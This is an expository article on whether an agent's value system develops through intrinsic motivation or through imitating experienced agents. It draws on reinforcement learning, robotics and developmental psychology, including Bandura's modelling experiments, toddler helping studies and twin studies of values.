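# Whether an agent's value system grows through intrinsic motivation or through imitating experienced agents

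## What a value system is and how it can change

An agent's value system is the part of it that determines what counts as good or bad for it and how much each thing counts. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers all use the idea, because an agent that acts without step-by-step instructions needs some way to rank possible outcomes. Some researchers in each field claim that a value system can grow either through the agent's own drives, such as curiosity, or through imitating more experienced agents, as children supposedly take their values from their parents. Testing this claim requires careful definitions, because researchers use "value" for at least three different things and an agent's behavior can change without its values changing.

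### Three uses of the word "value"

In ordinary speech and in most of psychology, a value is something a person cares about, such as honesty, friendship or a clean house. Values in this sense vary in strength. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017), who study how children learn morality, use "moral theory" to mean a set of principles about how to value other people, weighted so that some take precedence over others.

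Reinforcement learning gives the word "value" a technical meaning. A program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for every patch of floor it cleans. Its charging station in the hallway gives it no points but has a high value, because a full battery lets it clean many patches. If the owner moves the charger to the bathroom, the value of the hallway falls and that of the bathroom rises. The robot still gets points only for clean floors, so its values in the everyday sense have not changed.

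Roboticists use "value system" to mean a component of an agent. Merrick's *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning by Robots* (2010) defines it as a subsystem that determines which stimuli matter to the agent. It identifies important events and triggers goals for the rest of the robot to pursue. But a stimulus can matter without being good, as the sound of a smoke alarm does. The roboticists Pfeifer and Scheier, whom Rohde and Di Paolo quote in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, instead emphasize that an autonomous agent needs a way to judge what is good for it. The definition that opens this section follows Pfeifer and Scheier and adds the weights.

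Rohde and Di Paolo themselves doubt that such a component can be separated from the agent. They used simulated evolution (repeated selection and mutation) to produce a two-wheeled robot that drove towards lamps and also put out a signal tracking how close it had come. The signal was accurate, but it was based on a rule that counted light on the left sensor alone as good, and light on the right sensor alone or no light as bad. The rule worked only because this robot circled its lamps anticlockwise, with the lamp on its left. When the researchers used the signal to guide changes in the wiring between sensors and motors, the robot soon got worse at seeking light, and after 50 generations it was avoiding the lamp. The model is deliberately minimal and leaves open whether brains contain separate value modules, but it gives a reason to identify a value system by what an agent pursues across many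 situations, and to be wary of components that are merely labelled value systems.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. The cleaning robot's policy might be to vacuum when the floor is dirty and the battery is more than a fifth full, and otherwise to go and charge. The robot follows its policy to collect the rewards that the reward function defines, and it can acquire a better policy while the reward function stays the same.

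Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. In machines, it is a reward computed from the agent's own learning or state rather than from success at a set task. A household robot with such a reward might open unfamiliar cupboards because it earns points whenever its predictions of their contents improve, and it would stop once it knew the kitchen. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cognitive Modeling* (2024) sorts the existing designs into those that reward prediction, novelty and competence. In each of them, a designer usually builds in the reward for exploring from the start. The robot mainly gains knowledge and skill by exploring. For its value system to grow, it would have to start valuing something it found in the cupboards as an end in itself.

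The other route starts from a demonstration, which is a record of another agent's behaviour that a learner learns from. If a robot's camera records a resident loading the dishwasher, the resident is the demonstrator. In behavioural cloning, the learner copies the action the demonstrator took in each situation, without learning the reasons for it. A robot trained this way puts glasses on the top rack because the resident did, and if she always stopped halfway to check her phone, the robot stops halfway too. Supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a language model to reproduce example answers, works in much the same way. A model trained on a family's past replies to the school learns to write similar ones.

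Inverse reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, infers the reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. A resident who rinses only the greasy plates perhaps cares about both clean dishes and saving water. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a two-step method. It first learns what each value means in terms of behaviour by comparing pairs of action sequences, then estimates from one agent's conduct how much weight that agent gives each value. The second step assumes that the agent acts optimally according to its own values, so a resident who leaves the pans in the sink because she is exhausted would look like someone who does not mind dirty pans.

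However accurately an imitator infers another agent's values, its own value system grows only if it also adopts them. A burglar can work out that a family treasures its piano without coming to treasure the piano himself. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) distinguish an agent's learning of its own goals from observational learning about the goals and values of others, and they class imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as observational.

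### Where the claim comes from

The idea of comparing value systems in minds and machines is fairly old. Pugh (1979) argued that the brain and computerized decision systems share one basic design, which he called a "value-driven decision system". However, the idea that brains work this way and the idea that computerized systems do have largely separate histories.

The idea of value systems driven by intrinsic motivation comes from robotics. For Merrick, a value system lets a robot generate its own activity, whereas other robots depend on a designer or human teacher to set their goals. The teacher therefore substitutes for a value system rather than providing one. In *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, Yang (2023) describes an agent that starts life with innate values and acquires others through experience. Others may support the agent early on, but that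 support should fade.

The idea that agents acquire values by imitation comes from the study of children, where it is less certain than its popularity suggests. Ahn and Reeve (2021) describe the general view that children acquire values by growing into a culture, with their parents as the most immediate influence. They doubt that this explains every value, since some, such as the wish for meaningful relationships, may come from human nature. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, add that although there is much research on values, it has neglected the psychological mechanisms by which culture shapes them. Engineers who use childhood as an analogy are therefore relying on a process whose mechanism psychologists have not yet settled.

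Some AI researchers have compared the way an agent acquires values to the way a child does. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed an "infant" AI that infers and adopts the values of "mature" agents, including humans, and likened this to teaching children. In one of their simulations, the learner could not observe the other agent's actions. It repeated an action in a given situation, counted how often that situation recurred, and treated the frequency as a sign of what the other agent wanted. The other agent then received almost as much reward as when the learner was given that agent's rewards directly. The learner adopted the inferred values because its programmers had added them to its own reward. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, recommends teaching AI agents values in stages from "infancy", until violating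 them becomes intolerable to the agent. The proposal rests on an analogy with human development and the house-training of pets.

*What If* (Rolf and Crook, 2016), a paper presented at a workshop on ethics and intelligent agents, comes closest to combining both halves of the claim. It imagines a robot that forms new goals from a value system. The robot has built-in "egocentric" motivators, which include pain, pleasure, self-sustenance and intrinsic motivation. It also has social motivators, such as empathy and the need for acceptance, which are shaped by its dealings with people. The robot estimates how much future reward of both sorts a situation would bring, and makes the most promising situation its goal. Rolf and Crook present this openly as speculation, and they warn that a robot that learns its ethics from the people around it can learn bad ethics. This social learning also differs from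 the imitation in the claim, because the robot learns from how people react to its conduct rather than from what they do.

### Three kinds of change

An agent that learns from its own curiosity or from a demonstrator may change in any of three ways. It may behave differently while keeping the same values, weigh its existing values differently, or acquire a new value. Any of these can produce the same observed change in behaviour.

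*Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) supplies a convenient way to write this down. It describes a household agent with seven values, adapted from the ten categories of human motivation in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The agent scores a course of action by taking each measurable change in the world, multiplying it by a personal weight, and adding up the results:

score = (weight of value 1 × change in value 1) + (weight of value 2 × change in value 2) + …

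Suppose a simpler robot has two values, cleanliness and knowledge, each with weight 1. In a free hour it can make an inventory of the cupboards, which adds 4 units of knowledge, or wash the dishes, which adds 3 units of cleanliness. The inventory wins by 4 to 3. The robot then spends a week watching the resident wash up, and from then on it washes the dishes. At least three histories fit:

- It picked up the trick of soaking the dishes first and now gains 5 units of cleanliness from the job. Its weights are as they were.
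- Cleanliness now has weight 2, so the same 3 units count as 6.
- The resident's rest has become a third value, with weight 1. Washing up spares her 2 units of work, which brings the total to 5.

Nobody watching the sink could tell these apart. The robot might instead look after an empty flat, where it can make an inventory, wash dishes or dust, but where its work saves nobody else any effort. Dusting yields 3 units of cleanliness, the same as unskilled washing-up.

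| What changed | Inventory | Washing up at home | Washing up in the empty flat | Dusting in the empty flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New behaviour, old values | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| New weight on cleanliness | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New value: the resident's rest | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Only the robot with the new weight will choose dusting over the inventory, and only the robot with the new value will choose the inventory over washing up. A robot that had cloned the resident's behaviour would also wash up at home, even though its own sum still favoured the inventory by 4 to 3. What it did in the flat would depend on how closely the sink there resembled the one it knew.

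An agent can adopt a new goal without changing its value system. One of Rolf and Crook's robots, having run out of tasks, predicts that a cake would make its owner happy and decides to bake one. Baking the cake is a new goal, but the robot's value system already included the owner's approval, which makes the cake worth baking. The commentary *Fully Autonomous AI* reports a similar argument, that a system's values control changes to its goals.

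Researchers disagree about whether a value can ever be wholly new. Formally, a new value is just a weight that rises from zero, so a sceptic can always say that the agent had the value all along. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) rejects the AI researcher Shane Legg's view that value must be given before there can be intelligence. It argues that values emerge as the agent itself takes shape, and that at first they are incoherent and even conflict. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) let an agent begin with innate values and build new ones on top of them. They rely on a 1994 result by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues that a value system can acquire a new value without a teacher when the new value predicts behaviour related to an innate one. For example, a child who likes biscuits comes to like the rattle of the biscuit tin. If the liking fades once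 the tin stays empty, the rattle had value only in the reinforcement-learning sense, as a predictor of biscuits. There is a better case for calling it a value of its own if the liking lasts.

### Lifetimes and generations

A value system can also change without any individual changing. A maker of robot vacuums could, for example, retire the models customers return and base the next year's reward function on the models they keep. After ten years, new models might be rewarded for quietness, which the first model's reward function ignored, even though no robot's reward function changed after it left the factory. Natural selection works similarly on animals, and simulated evolution can shape the rewards of artificial agents.

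Gerald Edelman's theory of neuronal group selection, the source of the term "value system" in this part of robotics, attributes nearly all the change to evolution. As Rohde and Di Paolo report it, evolution has already specified an animal's value systems in the embryo, and they are not supposed to adapt later through their own evaluations. If this account were complete, curiosity and parents could teach an animal better ways to get what it was born to want, but they could not add to its value system. Yang's acquired values, by contrast, form within one life. The claim about drives and imitation concerns a single agent's lifetime, so a change that appears only between generations is evidence about where drives come from, not about how an agent's values grow.

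### Three questions for any case

When an agent's value system changes, the change may be in its behaviour, its weights or its list of values. The example of the dishes shows why observing behaviour in one setting is not enough to tell which of these has changed.

One test of a change in an agent's values is whether it lasts once its source, such as a demonstrator, a teacher or a stream of rewards, is gone. Psychologists speak of internalization when a standard first upheld by others comes to guide an agent in their absence, as when a child tidies her room with nobody at home. Potapov and Rodionov built a small test of this kind. Their simulated learner moved through a world with one dangerous state, about which its ordinary rewards carried no information. At first, it also received a "social" penalty of 100 points for the dangerous move. The researchers then switched off the penalty and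 reshuffled the ordinary rewards so that the learner had to keep learning. This made the test informative, because a program that has stopped learning will repeat its last policy whether or not it has internalized anything. In the simplest world, 30.2 per cent of a standard learner's states were then bad. The figure was 2.1 per cent for a learner that had stored its earlier estimates and kept counting them as an inner reward, the same as for a learner that never lost the penalty. In two less predictable worlds, the standard learner had 78.4 and 60.0 per cent bad states, while the learner with stored estimates had 8.9 and 2.1 per cent. The effect lasted because the researchers had programmed the storage step themselves, and the learner was taught through penalties, not imitation.

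One test of a change in values is whether it carries over to new situations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that children cannot learn case by case how to weigh one person's interests against another's, because moral principles have to cover situations that nobody they know has ever met. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that machines learning from people face the same difficulty, since humans care about far more than their actions can show and a learner has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He thinks machines can do this because human values have a rational structure that allows one value to be inferred from others. A robot that has seen its owner wash plates, mop floors and air the bedroom might then work out that she would want the fridge cleaned too, which a robot that had only copied her movements would have no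 basis for inferring.

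## Children and the adults they watch

The analogy with childhood assumes that children become kind or honest by watching kind and honest adults. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption since the 1960s. They have found that a child can adopt an adult's way of judging right and wrong after a single session, but also that toddlers help strangers without being shown how. The likeness between parents and children, the everyday observation behind the analogy, is weak evidence for imitation.

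### Copying a moral judgment

The standard experiment uses pairs of stories like those the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children. In one pair, John opens a dining-room door, not knowing that a tray of fifteen cups is behind it, and breaks them all. Henry climbs on a chair to get at the jam while his mother is out, and knocks over one cup. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier. Up to the age of about eight, children tended to blame John because he did more damage. Older children's value systems gave more weight to intention, so they blamed Henry, who was misbehaving when he knocked over the cup.

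Piaget thought children come to care about intentions by cooperating with other children, which forces them to rethink what rules are for, rather than by copying adults. He thought parents were partly to blame for younger children giving intentions little weight, since they forbid things like playing with electrical equipment whatever the child intends. If he was right, an adult's example alone should not produce the change, and no example should reverse it.

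In 1963, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald tested whether children would adopt an adult's way of making moral judgments, in an experiment that Utech (1971) describes in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments*. They used twelve pairs of stories to pick out 48 children who judged by intention and 36 who judged by damage. Each child then sat with a woman who had been told to judge the opposite way. An experimenter read stories to the woman and the child in turn, and each heard the other's answers. Immediately afterwards, a different experimenter read the child new stories in another room, without the woman. The children had moved significantly towards the woman's way of judging, and they kept to it in her absence. Those who had judged by intention moved back towards judging by damage about as readily as the others moved towards judging by intention, which Piaget's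 theory does not predict.

Bandura and McDonald also varied whether the experimenter praised the child for giving the new kind of answer. Children who watched a model changed their judgments just as much without praise as with it, while children who received praise but had no model did not change significantly. Watching a model was therefore more effective than being rewarded, at least when the reward was a few approving words.

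Cowan, Langer and colleagues (1969) thought Bandura and McDonald's experiment was too lenient a test of the hypothesis. Many of the children seemed to be in transition already, since on average about 20 per cent of their answers before the session went the way the model would push them. The final test came immediately after the session, and Bandura and McDonald counted only which character a child called naughtier, not the child's reasons. Cowan's group got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment with some children who had firm views, tested some of the children two weeks later, and recorded reasons as well as verdicts.

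It remained unclear what the children were learning from the model, because she named the naughtier character, explained her choice, and received the experimenter's approval for it. A child might have copied her choices, followed her reasoning, or noticed which answers pleased the experimenter. Dworkin (1968) separated these possibilities in a study of girls. He tried to move them all towards judging by intention, and he added a control group that heard the stories without any model. The girls changed most when the model gave her reasons, and the change held for three weeks.

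Utech then tried to shift children's judgments in both directions, separating the effect of a model's choices from the effects of her reasons and the experimenter's approval. The study included 100 boys and girls aged six to ten, half of whom firmly judged by damage and half by intention. Some saw only the model's choices, while others also heard her reasons, the experimenter's approval, or both. Three weeks later the children judged a new set of stories. The model's choices alone shifted both groups, and the experimenter's approval never increased the effect. Her reasons helped only the children moving from damage towards intention, who also moved further overall. Utech concluded that Bandura was right about the power of a model and that Piaget was partly right, because an explanation worked only when it favoured the more mature view.

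These results are the best experimental support for the imitation half of the claim. The change lasted for weeks after the model had gone and carried over to stories the child had not heard. However, the new stories had the same form as the old ones, so a child could answer them all with a simple rule, such as always picking the character who meant mischief. No one checked whether a child who had learned to excuse John would also forgive a little brother for breaking her toy by accident. Utech asked for more research on how moral judgment relates to moral behaviour. The children may have changed how much weight they gave to intentions, or they may have learned a new way of answering adults' questions about stories.

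According to Utech's summary, Bandura and Kupers reported in 1963 that people who watched a model adopted the model's standards for rewarding or punishing themselves. This result comes closer to a value system than a judgment about a boy in a story does, because someone who applies an adopted standard to her own performance has acquired a way of deciding what counts as good enough.

Adults also tell children what is wrong, and this may matter more than what the adults do. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, asked seven-year-olds about unfamiliar acts that involved someone's own body or the natural world and seemed to hurt nobody. The children were more likely to call an act wrong after an adult had spoken of it with disgust or anger. A child can learn this way without ever seeing the adult perform or avoid the act. The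 model in Dworkin's and Utech's experiments also gave explanations, so even these classic studies of imitation mix example with instruction.

### Infants who give away food

Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, studied 19-month-old infants. A man the infants had just met showed them a piece of banana, a blueberry, half a grape and a piece of strawberry, one at a time. For half the infants, he fumbled each fruit onto a tray beyond his reach and then stretched out his hand for it. For the other half, he threw each fruit onto the tray on purpose and did not reach for it. The second procedure checked whether infants simply like to return things to whoever had them last.

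When the man reached for the fruit, 14 of 24 infants (58 per cent) picked up a piece and gave it to him, compared with 1 of 24 (4 per cent) when he did not reach. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 48 new infants, whose parents brought them in just before a meal or snack. These infants had gone an average of 2.2 hours without food, compared with 1.3 hours in the first experiment, and they ate the fruit more often during the test. Even so, 9 of 24 (37.5 per cent) gave the man some when he reached for it, and none of the other 24 did when he did not reach. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave any fruit to the reaching man handed over all four pieces.

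Nobody in the laboratory showed the infants how to give, so they did not learn it by watching anyone there. Nobody asked them for the fruit in words or thanked them, either. On the first trial, 14 of the 48 infants who saw the man reach gave him the fruit, compared with 1 of the other 48. The experiment shows that many infants will give up food they like at 19 months, but it cannot show where the willingness comes from, since they have by then spent more than a year and a half in a family.

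Barragan and colleagues tested whether infants' giving varied with family background. They classed Asian and Hispanic families as coming from cultures that particularly value a child's connectedness to others. After allowing for whether the man reached, the share of trials on which infants gave fruit was about 31 percentage points higher among those from these backgrounds than among the rest, and about 14 points higher among those with siblings than among those without. The researchers urge caution about both figures. Of the 96 infants, parents described only 4 as Asian, 14 as multiracial and 6 as Hispanic or Latino, and families who volunteer for research are not typical. The study did not record income or what the parents did at home, so these infants might have seen more giving, received more encouragement to give, or differed in some unrelated way. This gap matters because a later University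 of Washington experiment took up the cultural comparison, using AI agents that learned altruism from two groups of players.

*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a review of research on humans and other animals, objects to calling the infants' behaviour food sharing. It argues that sharing requires an individual to control the food before giving it up. The fruit on the tray was not clearly the infant's, so the task closely resembles other tests in which a child hands back something an adult has dropped. The objection weakens the comparison with animals that share food, but it gives no reason to doubt that the infants were interested in what the man wanted.

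Watching others may still add to such an interest. Schuhmacher, Köster and Kärtner (2019), whom Barragan and colleagues cite, reported that 16-month-olds help more after watching someone else help. A child can start with an inclination to help and still take cues from others about when to act on it.

### Helping for its own sake

If toddlers help because they want to, rather than for rewards, then rewarding them might make them less willing to help. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested this idea, which comes from earlier work on intrinsic motivation, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*. In a 1973 experiment, children aged three to five who liked drawing drew less in their free time after they had drawn to earn a reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. One explanation is that children start to see the reward as their reason for drawing,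 so they no longer have a reason to draw once the reward is gone.

The toddlers first played with a machine that jingled when they dropped a cube into it. Then a woman at a desk dropped things such as pens and paper balls, and strained to reach them. When a child in one group handed something back, the woman gave the child a cube for the machine. In a second group, she thanked and praised the child by name. In a third, she took the object and carried on with her work. After a child had helped five times, the woman stopped giving cubes and praise. The child then had nine more chances to help, but each time had to walk away from a musical toy in the opposite corner.

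| What the child received at first | Trials with helping afterwards |
|---|---|
| A cube for the jingling machine | 53 per cent |
| Thanks and praise | 81 per cent |
| Nothing | 89 per cent |

The children who had earned cubes helped significantly less than those who had received praise or nothing, and those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that young children start out indifferent to other people and help only for what they get. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children may have seen helping as worth doing in itself until the cubes made it a way to get something better.

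With only 12 children in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. The sample also favored willing helpers, because another 18 children did not reach the second stage after they would not leave their parent, never helped, or did not help often enough. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might encourage a child with little inclination to help. The cubes did not destroy the motive to help, since only 2 of the 36 children stopped completely, although both had earned cubes. A student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), describes a repetition with four-year-olds in which no rewarded child stopped helping. This fits the finding that most children keep helping, but it does not settle whether rewards make them help less often.

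The toddlers may merely have been annoyed that the cubes had stopped. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) addressed a similar possibility with 96 older children in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*. Children who had received material rewards for sharing equally were later less willing to give up some of their own share to even out an unfair division than children who had received praise or nothing. Ulber and colleagues found that the children were not just retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards.

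Other findings also suggest that the motive does not depend on an audience. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarizes research in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone was watching or encouraging them. Children of 25 and 28 months will even solve a problem for an adult who is facing away and has not noticed it. *The roots of human altruism* (2008) says that such helping starts at 14 to 18 months and argues that feedback from others becomes important later, as children deal with a wider range of situations.

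Some of the feelings behind helping appear even earlier. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an experiment in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at a computer-made cry or an equally loud noise. The newborns could simply have been upset themselves. But by six months, babies who saw another baby crying tended to lean towards it, gesture to it or touch it, and seldom became upset themselves.

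The evidence therefore supports the idea that children have a drive of their own, though it is concern for other people rather than curiosity. It does not yet show that a value system grows out of this concern. A toddler who hands back a pen at 20 months and again at 30 months may have had the same value throughout. An example of growth would be a child who at first cared only about people she could see and later came to care about people she would never meet.

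### From obeying to caring

In the experiments with models, the child's judgment changed within one session. Parents usually hope for internalization, a slower and deeper change that holds when they are absent. Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, divided this process into two steps. The child must perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

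A child may misunderstand a parent's message, or understand it and reject it. Suppose a boy breaks a vase and blames the cat, and his father punishes the lie by taking away his bicycle for a week. If the boy thinks he is being punished for breaking the vase, he may become more careful with vases but keep lying. A clear and consistent message makes this mistake less likely. The boy may also understand the message but reject it because he thinks the punishment is unfair or does not care what his father thinks. Grusec and Goodnow argued that a child is more likely to accept a message that seems appropriate to the offence, comes from a parent the child wants to please, and feels like the child's own conclusion.

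The burglar who understood a family's love of its piano took only the first step, recognizing the value without adopting it. The two steps also explain how a child can adopt a value that no adult holds. The boy who becomes devoted to vases, for example, sincerely accepts a value his father never meant to teach him.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, describes acceptance as a matter of degree. A girl might tidy her room for any of these reasons:

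- *External regulation:* she wants her pocket money or fears a scolding.
- *Introjection:* nobody will scold her, but she would feel guilty or ashamed if she left the mess.
- *Identification:* she thinks a tidy room is worth having, because she can find her things.
- *Integration:* tidiness fits with other things she cares about, such as being considerate to the sister who shares the room.

Deci and Ryan do not claim that every child goes through these four in order. They also distinguish all four from intrinsic motivation, which would mean that the girl tidied because she enjoyed it. A person can wholly endorse a value and still find it tedious to live by, as when someone who values honesty fills in a tax return. The claim that values grow through either intrinsic motivation or imitation therefore leaves out the important possibility that a girl may start tidying because of a rule, without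 enjoying it or copying anyone, and come to care about it.

The theory also shows a weakness in testing a value by removing its source. If the girl's parents go away for a weekend, her room should get messy if she tidies only because of external regulation, but stay tidy if she acts from either guilt or real endorsement. Distinguishing guilt from endorsement would require asking her reasons, or seeing what she does when tidying no longer serves the purpose she gives for it. The same ambiguity arises when a computer model keeps obeying a caregiver's rule after the caregiver has gone.

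In both theories, children interpret what adults do and have some say in the values they adopt. Socialization researchers now mostly share this interest in how children acquire values. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they try to show how parents and others lead children to adopt their culture's values, and no longer try to refute the idea of an innate moral sense, as twentieth-century behaviourists did.

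### Why children resemble their parents

If children took most of their values from their parents, differences between families should show up clearly in both generations. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) looked for such differences in Germany, using questionnaires from 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and most of their parents. Each item described a person, such as someone who finds it very important to help the people around them, and respondents rated their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. The items covered eight of the ten values in Schwartz's theory.

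Children's values were only slightly similar to their parents'. Across the eight values, the correlations between parents and children ran from −0.02 to 0.23. A correlation of 1 means that the parents who score highest on a value always have the children who score highest, and 0 means there is no such tendency. Knowing how much a mother valued achievement would therefore help very little in predicting how much her daughter valued it.

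Twin studies help to explain even this slight likeness. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, their extra genetic similarity may be the reason. *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*, by Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues, reviews this design and its many extensions.

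In the German study, conformity correlated at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between same-sex fraternal twins.

- Genes: 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36. Doubling is necessary because fraternal twins lack only half of the genetic similarity.
- Shared surroundings: 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, the likeness of identical twins that genes do not explain.
- Everything else: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, since even identical twins raised together differ.

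Kandler and colleagues used a fuller model that also included the parents' answers and people's tendency to marry partners like themselves. It separates what parents pass on through upbringing or example from other influences that twins share, such as friends or a school. It also allows for overlap between genes and home, since parents with a genetic leaning towards independence may both pass on those genes and let their children decide things for themselves. The figures below are percentages of the differences between children.

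| Value | Genes | Parents' influence | Overlap of genes and home | Other shared surroundings | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 40 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 57 |
| Conformity | 27 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 62 |
| Security | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 85 |
| Self-direction | 39 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 56 |
| Average of all eight | 26 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 65 |

The last column includes both measurement error and experiences that the twins do not share. Correcting for unreliable answers lowers the column's average to 50 per cent and raises the genetic share to 37 per cent, but the part that comes from parents stays at 1 per cent.

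Genes can make children resemble their parents in self-direction, the value of thinking and choosing for oneself, without imitation. Genes account for 39 per cent of the differences between children in this value. A parent and child share half their genes, so genes alone should produce a correlation of about 0.20 between them. The actual correlations were between 0.13 and 0.23.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins had more similar values than fraternal twins did. Where the genetic contribution was significant, it ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared family home generally had weaker effects, and experiences outside it contributed to every value.

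Likeness between parents and children can mislead in other ways. They live in the same neighbourhood and may both respond to it. Children can also influence their parents, as when a boy who loves rules gets his parents to set more of them. And parents sometimes want their children to have different values from their own. If they succeed, the correlation is smaller even though they influenced their children.

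Twin studies do not rule out parental influence, however, because they explain why children differ from one another, not why they have values in the first place. If every parent taught kindness equally well, all children would be kind and none of the remaining differences between them would come from parents. The German children rated benevolence nearly 4.8 out of 6 on average and power 2.4, and their mothers' averages were similar, at 4.6 and 2.4. Kandler and colleagues suggest that families may pass on this general ranking. The same parents may also affect two siblings differently. If a father's strictness makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, the model counts his influence under "everything else".

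The genetic figures are also open to question. The newsletter post *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that cultural inheritance may follow the same pattern as genetic inheritance. If each parent contributes half of a child's culture, as with genes, some statistical models cannot separate the two influences without data on adopted or fostered children. Twin studies also assume that families do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If families do, the studies will attribute some of the effect of upbringing to genes. Parents could therefore have more influence than the genetic figures suggest, but a child's resemblance to a parent would still not be evidence of imitation. Researchers need experiments like Bandura and McDonald's, which assign a child to a model who is not a relative, to show that children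 imitate.

### Other accounts of moral learning

Imitation is one of several competing explanations of how children acquire moral values. Nichols notes that cultures all have moral prohibitions but differ in what they prohibit. First cousins may marry in Saudi Arabia but not in parts of Korea, and in parts of south India it depends on whether the parents who are siblings are the same sex. Because of this variety, children must learn a good deal. Nichols's entry covers learning from what people tell them, learning by association, an innate faculty for acquiring morality, and statistical learning.

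Learning by association is the simplest of these. A child who is scolded each time she hits her brother comes to feel uneasy at the thought of hitting. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, whom Utech quotes, defined conscience as a conditioned response of this kind. But people draw distinctions that unease does not explain. Nichols distinguishes between something people should not do and something they also have a duty to stop others from doing. Dropping litter may feel bad in both cases, but only in the second would a girl have a duty to stop a stranger from dropping a crisp packet.

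Nativists argue that children could not work out such distinctions without an innate faculty for morality. Some linguists make a similar argument about grammar. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contemporary nativists also accept that culture helps elaborate the innate moral sense.

A statistical learner could instead work out the distinction from the examples she meets, for example by using the size principle, which favours the narrowest rule that fits them. Suppose a girl is deciding between a narrow rule against dropping litter, which forbids 4 kinds of behaviour, and a wide rule that also forbids letting others drop it, which forbids 12. If adults' scoldings are a random sample of what the rule forbids, a scolding for one particular kind of dropping has a probability of 1 in 4 under the narrow rule and 1 in 12 under the wide one. Each scolding for dropping therefore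 favours the narrow rule by 3 to 1, and three of them, with no other scoldings, favour it by 27 to 1. She can infer that she may ignore other people's litter, without being told, because adults never complain when someone does.

In this account the child learns from adults without imitating them. She infers the rule from their reactions, so she could learn that littering is forbidden even from adults who scold her for it but litter themselves. At that point she only believes that the rule exists. Accepting it as her own is a further step, as it is for Grusec and Goodnow.

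Philosophers disagree about how much children learn from explicit teaching. May, in *Review of Nichols*, observes that Nichols relies heavily on parents' instruction, although parents rarely spell out the details of a rule. Few children hear a full account of when a white lie is acceptable. May thinks they learn this through experience and some reflection, when they see that nobody punishes white lies and that they don't mind being told one. A handbook chapter also called *Moral learning* (2018) argues that habit, emotional attunement to others and statistical learning each have significant limitations as explanations of moral judgment. Children probably combine several methods, and if so, a machine that only copied behaviour would use a small part of what a child uses.

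### How much do people learn by imitation?

Some researchers doubt that imitation matters as much as is usually claimed, even in childhood. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it plays little part in how people learn. Infants wave their arms, move their eyes and make noises, and find out what happens. No one shows them which muscles to move. Sutton concluded that learning from examples of correct behaviour is not the basic way that animals, including people, learn.

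Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic, or making a poisonous plant safe to eat, involves many steps that no individual could discover in a lifetime, so young people have to learn them from their elders, often without knowing why each step matters. Sutton accepted that imitation has a place, but regarded it as a small addition to trial and error and to learning to predict what comes next.

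Part of the disagreement is about what counts as imitation. A boy who watches his aunt throw a harpoon sees where her arm goes, but not the signals that her brain sends to her muscles. He has to find his own by practising. So Sutton can be right that the boy learns the throw by trial and error, and Patel can be right that he would never have tried it without his aunt. Behavioural cloning in machines is a poor model of what the boy does, because the training data contain the actions that the learner has to produce.

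The experiments on children support each side on a different point. Toddlers readily help others without a model or a reward, which fits Sutton's view that the basic motives come first. But in Bandura and McDonald's experiment, children changed their moral judgments after hearing a model, while praise alone, the condition closest to Sutton's trial and error, had no significant effect. Imitation can therefore play a large role in learning moral judgment, whatever its role in learning to move.

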